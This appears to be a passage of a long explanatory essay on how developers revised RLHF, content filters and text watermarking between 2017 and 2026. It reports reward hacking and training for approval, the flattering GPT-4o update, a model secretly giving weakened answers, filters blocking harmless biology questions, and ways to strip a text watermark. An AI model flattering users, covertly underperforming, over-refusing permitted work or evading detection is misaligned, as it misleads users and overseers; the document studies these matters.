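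These warnings became more definite over time. In 2017 the researchers treated the robot hand as a fixable problem and solved it by drawing lines on the screen to help evaluators judge depth. The unqualified statement that RLHF would not scale dates from 2022. Christiano's account of what he believed in 2015 is a recollection, but the 2018 proposals support it, since they were for successors to RLHF.

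Most of the warnings also came before OpenAI launched ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, so the method's inventors weren't making excuses for something that had already disappointed them. If anything, it had gone better than Leike expected. He wrote in his December essay that in 2017 he had thought it reasonably likely that the method wouldn't work at all, and that he would have been amazed if InstructGPT had matched a model five times its size.

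### Whether safety research sped up the AI industry

ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one critic argued that RLHF was nearly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. The critic estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI development as about $10 billion of extra investment, by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's value. If the critic is right, people who wanted more time to make AI safe helped reduce the time available.

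Christiano, who led OpenAI's work on RLHF for language models until he left at the start of 2021, defended that work. He attributed most of ChatGPT's success to its easy-to-use chat window and to improvements in the underlying model since GPT-3, which the public had not noticed until then. He thought training on written examples of good dialogue would have had a very similar effect, and that companies would soon have adopted RLHF whatever safety researchers did.

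He also doubted that holding RLHF back would have gained useful time, because people would have underestimated AI for longer and then discovered its abilities more abruptly. He expected most of the valuable safety work to happen once systems were nearly dangerous, when researchers could observe the failures they feared.

Christiano weighed any harm from RLHF against the benefit of having a basic method that works. More ambitious proposals also have to learn a reward from expensive human judgments. He wrote that before 2017, many researchers thought even this was impractical, so they took no interest in its deeper problems. Building RLHF let researchers see where it failed.

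Another commenter saw a contradiction: if companies would have developed RLHF anyway, the safety researchers' work on it had achieved nothing. Christiano replied that doing something sooner, and differently, matters. That reply supports the claim that the work was beneficial, but it also applies to the harm, since a commercial technology that arrives sooner speeds up the industry. Christiano accepted this, and his case depends on the harm being small.

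Christiano guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI closer by a few days. He and the critic were also closer on ChatGPT than they first appeared. The critic was counting all investment in AI, which he put at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano said he could probably accept that, and estimated that it would bring powerful AI one or two weeks closer. He guessed that not releasing ChatGPT at all would have caused a delay of one to four weeks.

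The critic thought this money hastened AGI three to five times as much as ordinary AI investment, which would raise the estimated speedup from one or two weeks to between three and ten. He also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had changed the race between companies far more than that. Nobody can check these guesses, because nobody can observe what would have happened after 2022 without ChatGPT.

The available comparisons don't settle how much of the success was due to RLHF either. OpenAI trained one GPT-3 successor, text-davinci-002, on examples and highly rated outputs, and the next, text-davinci-003, with RLHF. Christiano considered the difference between them real but modest, though the models may also have differed in other ways, including the text they learned from. The critic cited the aggressive behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023 as a sign of what happens without RLHF,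 but he relied on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained it.

Ouyang and colleagues provide cleaner evidence, because they compared models of the same size before and after training on human comparisons. Their results strongly suggest that RLHF added some commercial value, but they measured raters' preferences, and a product can sell for many other reasons. The critics are right that safety researchers improved a commercial product. Christiano has the stronger argument about how large the effect was, at least if we set aside the small chance of a much larger effect on the race.

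RLHF's intended successors have drawn the same complaint. *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research* argues that, from one point of view, work on helping people supervise stronger AI looks mostly like work on making AI more capable. It also warns against the excuse that someone else would do the work anyway, because at some point one researcher's refusal can shift what others consider acceptable. The complaint would apply to almost any method that makes AI do what people want, since people pay for such AI.

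### Training for approval

Leike explained RLHF's central weakness to 80,000 Hours. The method trains a system to avoid the mistakes that people would find, but developers want it to avoid the mistakes it can recognize itself. These aims differ wherever raters miss something. Suppose a model can write a program with or without a subtle bug. If the rater can't see the bug, both versions earn the same reward, and the faulty one earns more if it looks tidier. Raters miss more as tasks get harder, so the problem grows as models become more capable.

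InstructGPT already showed, harmlessly, how raters' tastes end up in a model. OpenAI had told its raters to reward answers that admit uncertainty. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this was partly why the model hedged on simple questions. Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it replied that there was no clear answer and offered several theories, including that a sock might help the brain come out of its altered state. The answer has the tone of a careful expert and accepts an absurd premise. (Ouyang and colleagues blamed that second fault on a shortage of questions with false premises in the training data.)

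Some critics go further and argue that RLHF makes other problems harder to see. *RLHF is the worst possible thing done when facing the alignment problem* (September 2024) says that the method "advances AI and covers up misalignment". A model that has learned to avoid anything that looks bad provides less evidence about what else may be wrong with it.

Christiano answered that researchers can still train models without RLHF. They can also train a model on the judgments of deliberately weak raters, then have stronger raters check whether the model learned to mislead the weak ones. This would produce realistic examples of the deception researchers fear, which are otherwise hard to get.

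Leike had some evidence on this in December 2022. OpenAI had compared how well its models could recognise a flawed answer with how well they could point out the flaw when asked. A large gap would have meant that the models could detect flaws they weren't reporting. The gap was surprisingly small, although it did not shrink in larger models. This was reassuring about the models of 2022, which could do little that their raters didn't understand, but not about the far stronger models that followed.

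Christiano's answer works for a laboratory that looks for hidden faults, but it is less reassuring when a company releases a model without testing for the fault it has.

### The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on Friday 25 April 2025. By Sunday it was clear that the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and telling them what they wanted to hear. It also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the matter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. In it, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted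 in Willison, 2025).

In its fuller account of 2 May, OpenAI explained what had gone wrong in training. The company trains its models on several reward signals, which measure whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, follow its published rules for model behaviour, and appeal to users. The update added another signal, from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

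Changing only the weight given to user ratings can make a model much more agreeable, as an invented example shows. Suppose the main signal favours the blunt answer 60 to 40, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings favour the agreeable one 70 to 30, and β is 0.1 as before. If the ratings make up 20% of the total reward, the trained model gives the agreeable answer about 18% of the time. At 40%, it does so about 72% of the time, even though users' preferences and the main signal haven't changed.

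OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem for a related reason. The small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but they were judging the model by much the same standard that had made it flattering. Leike had told 80,000 Hours two years earlier that a model shouldn't be tested on the thing it was trained for. OpenAI's release checks included no test for flattery, even though its staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Some of its expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company chose to trust the users' reactions instead, which it later called the wrong decision.

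This is good evidence that training on approval can produce flattery in a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It is weaker evidence against RLHF as a whole, because the added signal came from ordinary users reacting to answers about their own lives, while InstructGPT's raters were trained contractors who followed written instructions and judged other people's prompts. OpenAI was also cautious about the cause, saying that the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had "likely" amplified the shift and that the model's memory of past chats sometimes made flattery worse.

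OpenAI responded by promising to test for flattery before each release and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when its metrics looked good. It did not promise to stop training on users' reactions.

### What now supplements human ratings

The successors that Leike, Schulman and Wu described in August 2022 keep the reward model and try to improve the human judgments it is trained on. They were mostly pursuing recursive reward modelling, in which AI assistants help people evaluate work that is too hard to judge unaided. A person who can't find every bug in a large program may still be able to check one an assistant points out. OpenAI had already trained a model to criticise summaries, and people who read its criticisms found 50% more flaws.

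The approach depends on judging work being easier than producing it. Leike gave many examples in his December 2022 essay, from smartphones to academic papers, which take months to write but hours to review. He also gave a counterexample that matters for safety. If a system may have hidden something harmful in a program, nobody can safely run the program to test it, and rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding the flaw.

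Other researchers replaced the human rater with a model. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) reports that people liked models trained on AI ratings as much as models trained on human ratings, and that the models trained on AI ratings were better at producing harmless dialogue. Using AI raters removes much of the cost of human labour, but people were still the final judges in that comparison, so it can't show whether AI raters catch what people miss. OpenAI had warned in August 2022 that AI assistance could amplify small biases in the assistant.

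By 2025, human approval was only one of several signals in OpenAI's training, and the examples its models imitated came from both people and existing models. In *Alignment is not solved*, from January 2026, Leike discusses another option for research that is hard to score, which is to write a rubric, train against it, and refine it until models find it hard enough to game. Models can exploit a rubric much as the robot hand exploited the camera, and Leike treats this as something to expect and repair.

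His long-term aim has changed little. In 2022 he wanted to build an AI system that could do alignment research, then have it work on the harder problem of aligning systems much smarter than people. In January 2026 he still wanted a model that was as good as human researchers at that work and that they could trust more than themselves. "Just because a problem is solvable, this doesn't mean it's solved," he told Transformer for its article *No, alignment isn’t solved*.

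OpenAI has not fully kept to its alignment researchers' plan to give raters more help with harder tasks. The thumbs-up signal of April 2025 instead used quick reactions from people who had no help. OpenAI did not announce this as a change of approach. A method that its inventors regard as a stopgap can stay in use, and even spread, if it keeps making the product more popular.

### Did anyone reverse?

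Advocates who plan to replace a method name its limit and intended successor while still promoting it, before it runs into trouble. When they later move on, they don't contradict their earlier position. The Pretrial Justice Institute left no record of such a plan in 2017.

*Compendium of problems with RLHF* distinguishes plain RLHF, as in ChatGPT, from its broader use as a building block, and describes only the second as potentially useful for alignment. If unaided judgments by ordinary people were central to RLHF, Leike's later work gives up something important. Christiano and colleagues listed teaching by non-experts among their aims in 2017, but they put more weight on learning a goal from human preferences instead of writing it as a formula, and successor methods still learn goals this way.

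Leike did not reverse his position on RLHF. He backed the method from the start (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017, *Learning through human feedback*) and was calling it insufficient while he led the OpenAI team that was perfecting it. His 2023 statement that RLHF won't scale sounds like a repudiation on its own, but he had published the same judgment in March 2022, the month of the InstructGPT paper. He continued to treat RLHF as the method to extend, and his February 2023 talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (Leike, 2023), was about how to scale it.

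Christiano did not reverse his position either. He wrote in 2023 that he still stood behind his reasons for the work, and he favoured improving RLHF with better feedback and tougher tests. He agreed that there would be a powerful argument against the research if training on human evaluations could never lead to safe systems, because most of the benefits he claimed would then not be real.

Schulman co-wrote both the InstructGPT paper and the August 2022 statement of its limits. A commenter on Christiano's post believed that Schulman's team then built ChatGPT, which fits the view that the method was useful for current models but inadequate for later ones. Amodei signed the 2017 warning about the robot hand and later led Anthropic, which had its own RLHF operation by early 2023, as Christiano's main critic noted. Nothing cited here shows that either man repudiated the method.

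OpenAI has revised the method by adding other signals and, after April 2025, more tests. Its 2025 account still describes training that rewards higher-rated answers, and it presents user feedback as useful even though that feedback had just caused harm.

The harshest judgments of RLHF come from people who had not promoted it as a safeguard, so they are criticisms rather than reversals. Many of these critics were repeating a limit that RLHF's developers had already conceded. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* describes RLHF's likely failure on superhuman models as "widely acknowledged by everyone working on it", and complains that the field had no adequate plan and too few people working on a replacement.

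## Content filters: broad blocking loses support while narrow blocking gains it

Developers can filter a language model's output in three ways. They can filter the text it learns from, use RLHF to teach it to decline requests, or filter the messages between the model and its users.

Filters on training data delete documents before training starts. The simplest kind is a blocklist, which drops every document that contains a banned word. A model can't easily repeat material it wasn't trained on, but developers who regret a deletion have to train the model again.

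Filters on requests and answers are usually classifiers, separate programs that score how likely each message is to be harmful. If the score passes a threshold, the system refuses or hands the request to a weaker model. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful messages but also more harmless ones. Developers can retrain a classifier without changing the main model, so these filters are the easiest safeguards to adjust.

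Trained refusals come from the model's weights. They can depend on the whole conversation, but users can sometimes talk a model out of them.

### Dialect bias in toxicity filters

Toxicity filters look for hateful, abusive or offensive language. Much of that language targets minorities, so the filters were supposed to protect them. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, July 2019) showed that the filters wrongly flagged many messages written in African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans.

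"The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection" (2019) describes classifiers trained on two widely used collections of tweets labelled by paid raters, one of about 25,000 tweets and the other of about 100,000. The first classifier flagged 46% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9% of those in white-aligned English. The second wrongly labelled 26% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as abusive, compared with 4.5% of those in white-aligned English. Perspective, a toxicity scoring service from Google's Jigsaw unit, gave "I saw him yesterday" a score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%.

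Software had estimated each tweet's dialect from its words, which could have distorted the comparison, so Sap and colleagues also ran their classifiers on tweets by people who had reported their own race. The classifiers were 1.5 times as likely to label tweets by Black authors offensive.

If raters label more of one group's messages offensive, some gap in false alarms between groups is unavoidable, as with risk scores in court. But those labels depended on what the raters knew. In an experiment with 1,351 tweets, raters with no extra information judged 42.5% of the tweets in African American English offensive to someone. That share fell to 33.1% when the researchers told raters the dialect, and to 30.1% when they asked raters to consider the author's likely race. Three quarters of the raters were white, and some may have given lower ratings only to avoid seeming prejudiced. Even so, a classifier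 trained on the labels given without the extra information would have learned to flag some tweets as toxic because raters were unfamiliar with the dialect.

Other researchers published related warnings before and after that paper:

- In 2018 Lucas Dixon and others showed that words naming an identity can become false signals of toxicity because they appear so often in abusive training examples, according to a review, *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026).
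- In May 2019 Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found the same dialect bias in all five datasets they tested. Davidson and Weber had helped create one of the two collections that Sap and colleagues used.
- In 2021 Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes found that a popular scoring service rated many American drag queens' accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists, as *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* also recounts.
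- In 2022 researchers found that raters with more racist beliefs were less likely to call anti-Black language toxic and more likely to call African American English toxic, according to the same review.

Two papers from April 2021 extended work on the problem from social media to language models. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined C4, a huge collection of web pages used to train several well-known models. C4's makers had removed every page containing a word from a list first written to keep rude suggestions out of a search engine's autocomplete.

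The list removed 30 million pages, about 8% of the total, but 21% of the text, presumably because longer pages are more likely to include a banned word. It removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in white-aligned English. When Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed pages by topic, only 31% fell into groups that were mostly sexual. Other groups concerned medicine, law and politics, including debates about same-sex marriage. The dialect figures are estimates, because software trained on tweets had to classify whole web pages, but only an enormous error in that software could explain the gap between dialects.

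Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, tested four ways of making GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, less toxic:

- training it further on inoffensive text
- using a classifier to adjust its internal state as it writes
- combining its predictions with those of a smaller model trained on inoffensive text
- having it write ten answers and keeping the least toxic

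They measured the damage partly by perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 50 means that predicting the next word is as hard as choosing among 50 equally likely words.

Detoxifying GPT-2 by adjusting its internal state multiplied its perplexity by 2.1 on inoffensive tweets in white-aligned English and by 4.3 on inoffensive tweets that mentioned a minority identity. Stronger detoxification widened the gap. The original GPT-2 had about three times the perplexity on African American English as on white-aligned English, and strong detoxification with the smaller model raised that ratio to almost 400. Raters also compared how detoxified and original models completed 100 tweets from their first halves. The detoxified models wrote less toxic endings but drifted off topic, especially when the tweet was in African American English.

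Xu and colleagues acknowledged that some of this damage came from training the methods on website comments and testing them on tweets. But that mismatch should hurt every dialect, so it doesn't readily explain why applying the methods more strongly hurt one dialect so much more.

None of these researchers turned against filtering itself. Sap and colleagues wanted to give raters more context. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, trained a classifier to ignore signs of dialect, which greatly reduced false alarms on African American English with little loss of accuracy. Two of Xu's co-authors, Suchin Gururangan and Maarten Sap, had worked on detoxifying language models in 2020, so they come closest to early advocates who changed their minds, but in the 2021 paper they called for better data and training. Dodge and colleagues made the firmest rejection,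 recommending against using blocklists to build datasets from the web. This doesn't count as a reversal, because they were criticizing one crude method that others had chosen.

### Why an accurate filter can block mostly harmless messages

Even when a filter treats every dialect equally, most of the messages it blocks can be harmless. The table shows what happens to a million messages if the filter catches 95% of the harmful ones and blocks only 1% of the harmless ones.

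| Harmful messages | Correctly blocked | Wrongly blocked | Harmless share of all blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 95,000 | 9,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,500 | 9,900 | 51% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 950 | 9,990 | 91% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95 | 9,999 | 99% |

The filter is the same in every row. As harmful messages become rarer, it catches fewer of them, but the number of false alarms hardly changes. For even half the blocks in the last row to be correct, the developers would have to cut the false alarm rate from 1% to about 0.01%.

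The filter in the last row wrongly blocks about 105 messages for each harmful one it stops, so it is still worth having if one harmful message does more damage than 105 wrongful blocks. It is doubtful that a rude comment does, particularly if the wrongful blocks fall mainly on one group of people, but easy to accept that instructions for making a biological weapon would. People who agree on every error rate can therefore reasonably support one filter and oppose the other.

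### The end of Perspective

Jigsaw is closing Perspective, the service that scored those tweets unevenly. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets 31 December 2026 as the last day and offers no direct help with moving to another tool. Jigsaw cited advances in AI, lower demand for a standalone toxicity service, and its own changing mission, but did not mention bias.

The critics of 2019 may have damaged Perspective's reputation, but Jigsaw did not link them to the closure in its announcement. It praised the service's achievements and referred users to other tools the service had inspired. By Jigsaw's account, the closure was therefore a replacement rather than a repudiation of toxicity filtering.

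Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) pointed out in April, in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, that researchers will lose a common tool for measuring toxicity. Even people who had documented the bias of toxicity filters relied on Perspective. Xu and colleagues, for instance, used it to decide which of their test tweets were toxic.

### OpenAI's changes to refusals and adult content

OpenAI changed how it trained its models to refuse requests when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. It had trained earlier models to either answer in full or decline, depending on the request. The new training focuses on the content of the answer instead, so a model can, for example, explain the general principles behind a risky chemical reaction but leave out the quantities and steps that would help someone cause harm. OpenAI revised the safeguard by giving up the all-or-nothing choice, but it still wanted to withhold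 dangerous details.

In October 2025, OpenAI announced that it would let adults use ChatGPT for erotica. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told critics that the company was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*).

OpenAI delayed this "adult mode" twice and shelved it indefinitely in March 2026, after objections from staff, advisers and investors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). OpenAI said it wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment first, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026). But it had as much reason to study those effects in October, when it announced the feature. Only the objections, or at least their force, had changed by March. In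 September 2026 adult mode still had no launch date, and ChatGPT still restricted erotica, as noted in Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

OpenAI therefore announced that it would loosen a filter and then kept the filter. The company changed a product plan, but in explaining why, it did not withdraw the principle Altman had defended about what adults should be allowed to do.

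On 18 August 2026, OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for users it identifies as 13 to 17, with stricter limits on self-harm, violence, eating disorders, dangerous activities and sexual content. This version also must not suggest that it has feelings for the user. Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, took this as an admission that OpenAI knows how to make its chatbot less harmful but chooses not to for adults. That inference is hasty, because a stricter filter also blocks more harmless conversations, and a company can reasonably accept that for a 14-year-old but not for a novelist or a nurse.

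It is less clear that the stricter filters work. *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Common Sense Media, an American child safety group, tested the teen version and found that promised protections weren't working. The group reported failures in five key areas and called the product an unacceptable risk (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). This advocate of protection complained that the filters blocked too little, whereas the fairness researchers had complained that filters blocked too much.

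### Anthropic's hidden limit on AI research

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a filter on requests for help developing frontier language models, such as building the infrastructure to train them. Fable would give deliberately weakened answers to these requests without telling users. Anthropic disclosed this in a paragraph of the model's 319-page system card, a document about its safety and abilities, and estimated that it would affect 0.03% of traffic.

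Anthropic's reason was that recent models can speed up AI development. Its terms already barred people from using Claude to build competing models, and it argued that a technical limit would stop those "most willing to violate these terms" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*).

Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that objections began within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the secret loss of access "appalling". Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, argued that Anthropic would still use its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, so AI would advance anyway and power would become more concentrated. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy strengthened the charge that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly.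 The Next Web (2026) reports that the critics included safety researchers who usually defend Anthropic.

Anthropic backed down within two days. A spokesperson apologised and told Goldman, "We made the wrong tradeoff." The company then openly sent flagged requests to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, as it already did with requests about cybersecurity and biology.

Anthropic's explanation, reproduced by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, describes the real difficulty of making a visible filter robust, which takes time because people can probe the filter to find its limits. A hidden filter is harder to probe, so Anthropic could aim it more narrowly, with fewer false alarms, and release the model sooner. The company's spokesperson warned that users might now see more false alarms.

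Yet secrecy also removed the usual check on false alarms, because users can't report a block they don't know about. The firm SemiAnalysis said Fable was giving it worse help with running AI models on graphics chips, though it is unclear whether Anthropic meant to limit that work. While the filter was hidden, users could neither tell whether a poor answer was deliberate nor test the 0.03% estimate.

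Anthropic repudiated the secrecy but kept the restriction. Willison welcomed the disclosure but wanted the company to drop this whole category of refusals, which it hasn't done. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, which covers the current Fable 5.2, still lists distributed training infrastructure and AI chip design among the requests that go to an Opus model. The trade-off was the same on 11 June as on 9 June, so Anthropic probably ended the secrecy because of the outcry.

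### Filters against biological and chemical weapons

Anthropic extended its weapons filters in the same release. It had long blocked a narrow set of questions related to bioweapons, under the policy that also contained its promise to pause. In June 2026 it wrote that it was no longer certain this was enough. It was worried about well-resourced people seeking help with dangerous biology, and its models had become much better at real scientific work.

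One example came from gene therapy, which uses simple viruses to deliver genes. Anthropic asked its models to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Without special training, models of Fable's class outperformed programs built for working with proteins. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic therefore widened the filter so that Fable passed most requests about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8, even though the harm Anthropic wanted to prevent was still narrow.

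A small test that month, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, shows how broad it was. The test put 120 harmless multiple-choice questions to Fable, fifteen from each of eight subjects:

| Subject | Blocked |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| High-school mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

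One blocked question was about natural selection in giraffes. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions. With fifteen questions per subject, chance could explain the difference between high-school biology and virology, but not the difference between the life sciences and philosophy.

The 36% overall block rate is a poor measure of ordinary use because the test deliberately included subjects close to dangerous ones. Anthropic reported that all its filters together triggered in less than 5% of sessions. That average also covers wide variation between users, since a biology student would have triggered the filter constantly and a historian almost never.

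Anthropic had expected this. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026), Anthropic explained that it had knowingly blocked almost all biology at launch because waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the model by weeks or months. It had since rewritten the filter's rules with advice from outside experts and retrained the filter. In its tests, these changes cut biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85%, mostly by allowing everyday questions about health and schoolwork.

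That figure is consistent with harmful requests being rare. If the new filter still catches what Anthropic considers dangerous, as the company says it generally does, then about 85% of the earlier blocks stopped requests that Anthropic now thinks Fable can safely answer.

The remaining false alarms fall mainly on professional scientists. Anthropic acknowledged in August that Fable wasn't yet usable for professional biology or drug development, and its help page for Fable 5.2 still advises against using it for either. These false alarms happen because legitimate work can look just like dangerous work. Making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom.

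The filters also cause smaller problems. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how independent testers of Fable had to search logs to find out which answers had come from Opus. And because a refusal can help an attacker work out what the filter blocks, Anthropic charges for some blocked biology requests even when the user receives no answer, so a false alarm can cost the user money.

The benefits are harder to measure. Anthropic reported that outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a general way round its cybersecurity filters without finding one, although the UK AI Security Institute made some progress towards one. The announcement gives no comparable result for biology. The case for the weapons filters therefore rests mainly on how bad a single success could be.

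That case is still much stronger than the case for blocking rude words. Each mistaken block does less harm because the user usually gets an answer from a weaker but still capable model, while the harm the filter is meant to prevent could be many deaths. Anthropic is also trying to reduce the burden on scientists by checking who they are. Its Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved professionals access to several Claude models with looser biology filters, although Fable is not on the list.

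## Text watermarking: built, shelved, and revived by law

A text watermark lets someone with a secret key test whether a particular model wrote a text. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin who had mostly studied quantum computing, designed one in the autumn of 2022 while on leave at OpenAI. He told the podcast host Daniel Filan in 2023 that every student would be tempted to let GPT do their homework, and that he expected states and companies to use such models for propaganda, spam and hoaxes. In August 2026, he wrote in *Anthropic's LLM watermarking* that, as far as he knew, his was the first watermark proposed for a large language model.

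### How the scheme works

A language model assigns a probability to every candidate for the next token (a word or piece of a word), and a random number generator picks one. Aaronson's scheme keeps the probabilities and replaces the random number generator.

For each candidate, a formula combines the secret key, the candidate and the few words before it into a number r between 0 and 1. These numbers look random to anyone without the key, but anyone who has it can compute them again. If p is a candidate's probability, the model picks the word with the largest value of

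r^(1/p)

Suppose the model has written "The soup was still" and gives "hot" a probability of 60% and "warm" 40%. If the key gives "hot" 0.5 and "warm" 0.8, the two values are 0.31 and 0.57, and the model writes "warm". If the preceding words were different, the numbers would be different too, and the model might write "hot".

The exponent keeps the watermark from biasing the model towards either word. The word with the largest r^(1/p) also has the smallest −ln(r)/p, and if r is random, −ln(r)/p behaves like the wait for a bus on a line that averages p buses a minute. When one line averages 0.6 buses a minute and another 0.4, the next bus comes from the first line 60% of the time. So "hot" is still chosen 60% of the time across many sentences.

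The scheme's remaining flaw is that the same few words always produce the same numbers, so a repeated phrase can lead to a repeated choice. Christ, Gunn and Zamir later improved the scheme so that no practical test can distinguish marked text from unmarked text without the key.

The detector checks a text by recomputing r for each word in it and adding up −ln(1−r). It needs the key and the text, but not the user's prompt or the model's probabilities. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) explain that a detector has to work without these because people who need to identify AI text usually have only the text.

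In unmarked text, the words are unrelated to the key, so r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation of −ln(1−r) are then both 1. A 200-word text therefore scores about 200, with a standard deviation of √200, or about 14.

Now suppose the model chose each of the 200 words from two equally likely options, so it always took the one with the larger r. The average of −ln(1−r) for the larger of two random numbers is 1 + 1/2, so the marked text scores about 300, seven standard deviations above the unmarked average. A detector that flags every score above 250 would wrongly flag roughly one unmarked text in 2,000 and miss a similar share of marked ones.

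With n equally likely options, the average score per word is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n:

| Equally likely options for each word | Average score per word | Average total for 200 words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 200 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 300 |
| 4 | 2.08 | 417 |
| 10 | 2.93 | 586 |

The first row shows why predictable text carries no signal. When only one word will do, the model writes it whatever its r is, so the score is the same as for unmarked text. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of Isaac Newton's *Principia*, after which only "Mathematica" is right. Code carries less signal than prose because it gives the model fewer choices, though Aaronson pointed out that variable names, spacing and the order of a+b or b+a still leave plenty of choice.

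Rewording removes the signal because a replacement word has no connection to the key. It also changes the numbers for the words that follow, which depend on the words before them. Suppose each r depends on a word and the four before it, and an editor replaces a quarter of the words at random. A word keeps its original r only if all five are untouched, which happens about 24% of the time (0.75^5). The expected score drops from 300 to about 224, and a detector with a threshold of 250 would usually miss the text.

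Someone can remove the mark with little effort by having a second model paraphrase the text or translate it into French and back. They can also ask for an emoji after every word and then delete the emojis, which leaves the words intact but changes what comes before each one. Anyone running a model with open weights can switch the watermark off.

### OpenAI's watermark from 2022 to 2024

Hendrik Kirchner, a colleague of Aaronson's at OpenAI, implemented and tested the scheme. Aaronson described it publicly that November, and at the end of 2022 he said OpenAI planned to present the work in more detail within months. The Decoder (2024) reported that OpenAI had not done so by August 2024.

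In July 2023, OpenAI and six other companies made voluntary promises to the White House, including one on watermarking. That promise covered audio and visual content generated by their systems but not text, so OpenAI did not break it by leaving ChatGPT's writing unmarked.

OpenAI withdrew its public text detector the same month. The detector was an unreliable classifier that guessed from the wording alone whether a machine had written a passage. Its failure is not evidence against the watermark, because the detector did not check for one.

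On 4 August 2024 the Wall Street Journal revealed that OpenAI had a working watermark. Staff had discussed the project for about two years, and it had been ready for about one. The newspaper's sources said the detector was 99.9% effective when it had enough text. OpenAI had last debated the watermark in early June, when it decided to look at less controversial alternatives. It also wanted a plan by the autumn for influencing public opinion and legislation, because without one, according to an internal document, "we risk credibility as responsible actors".

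After the report appeared, OpenAI confirmed that the watermark existed. A spokesperson called it technically promising but said the company was weighing important risks while it researched alternatives.

OpenAI shelved the watermark without repudiating it. Its only public commitment was Aaronson's remark about presenting the work, which was weaker than a promise to use the watermark. Before August 2024, OpenAI seems to have let that commitment lapse. It then explained the delay but still did not say that it opposed marking text.

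### The two surveys and OpenAI's stated worries

*There's a Tool to Catch Students Cheating With ChatGPT* (Willison, 2024) quotes a Wall Street Journal passage about two surveys that OpenAI commissioned or ran in April 2023. In the first, people around the world supported the idea of an AI detection tool by four to one. In the second, 69% of ChatGPT users thought cheating-detection technology would lead to false accusations, and nearly 30% expected to use ChatGPT less if OpenAI watermarked its text and a competitor did not.

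The results are compatible because members of the public can want AI text to be detectable while people who use ChatGPT for their own writing would rather not have it detected. The second survey also asked specifically about OpenAI acting alone, a condition that later accounts often omit. The law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka, for example, wrote in 2026 that nearly a third of users would use the product less if OpenAI watermarked it. The question measured how much use OpenAI might lose by moving first, and it doesn't show how many users would leave if every major company had to mark its text.

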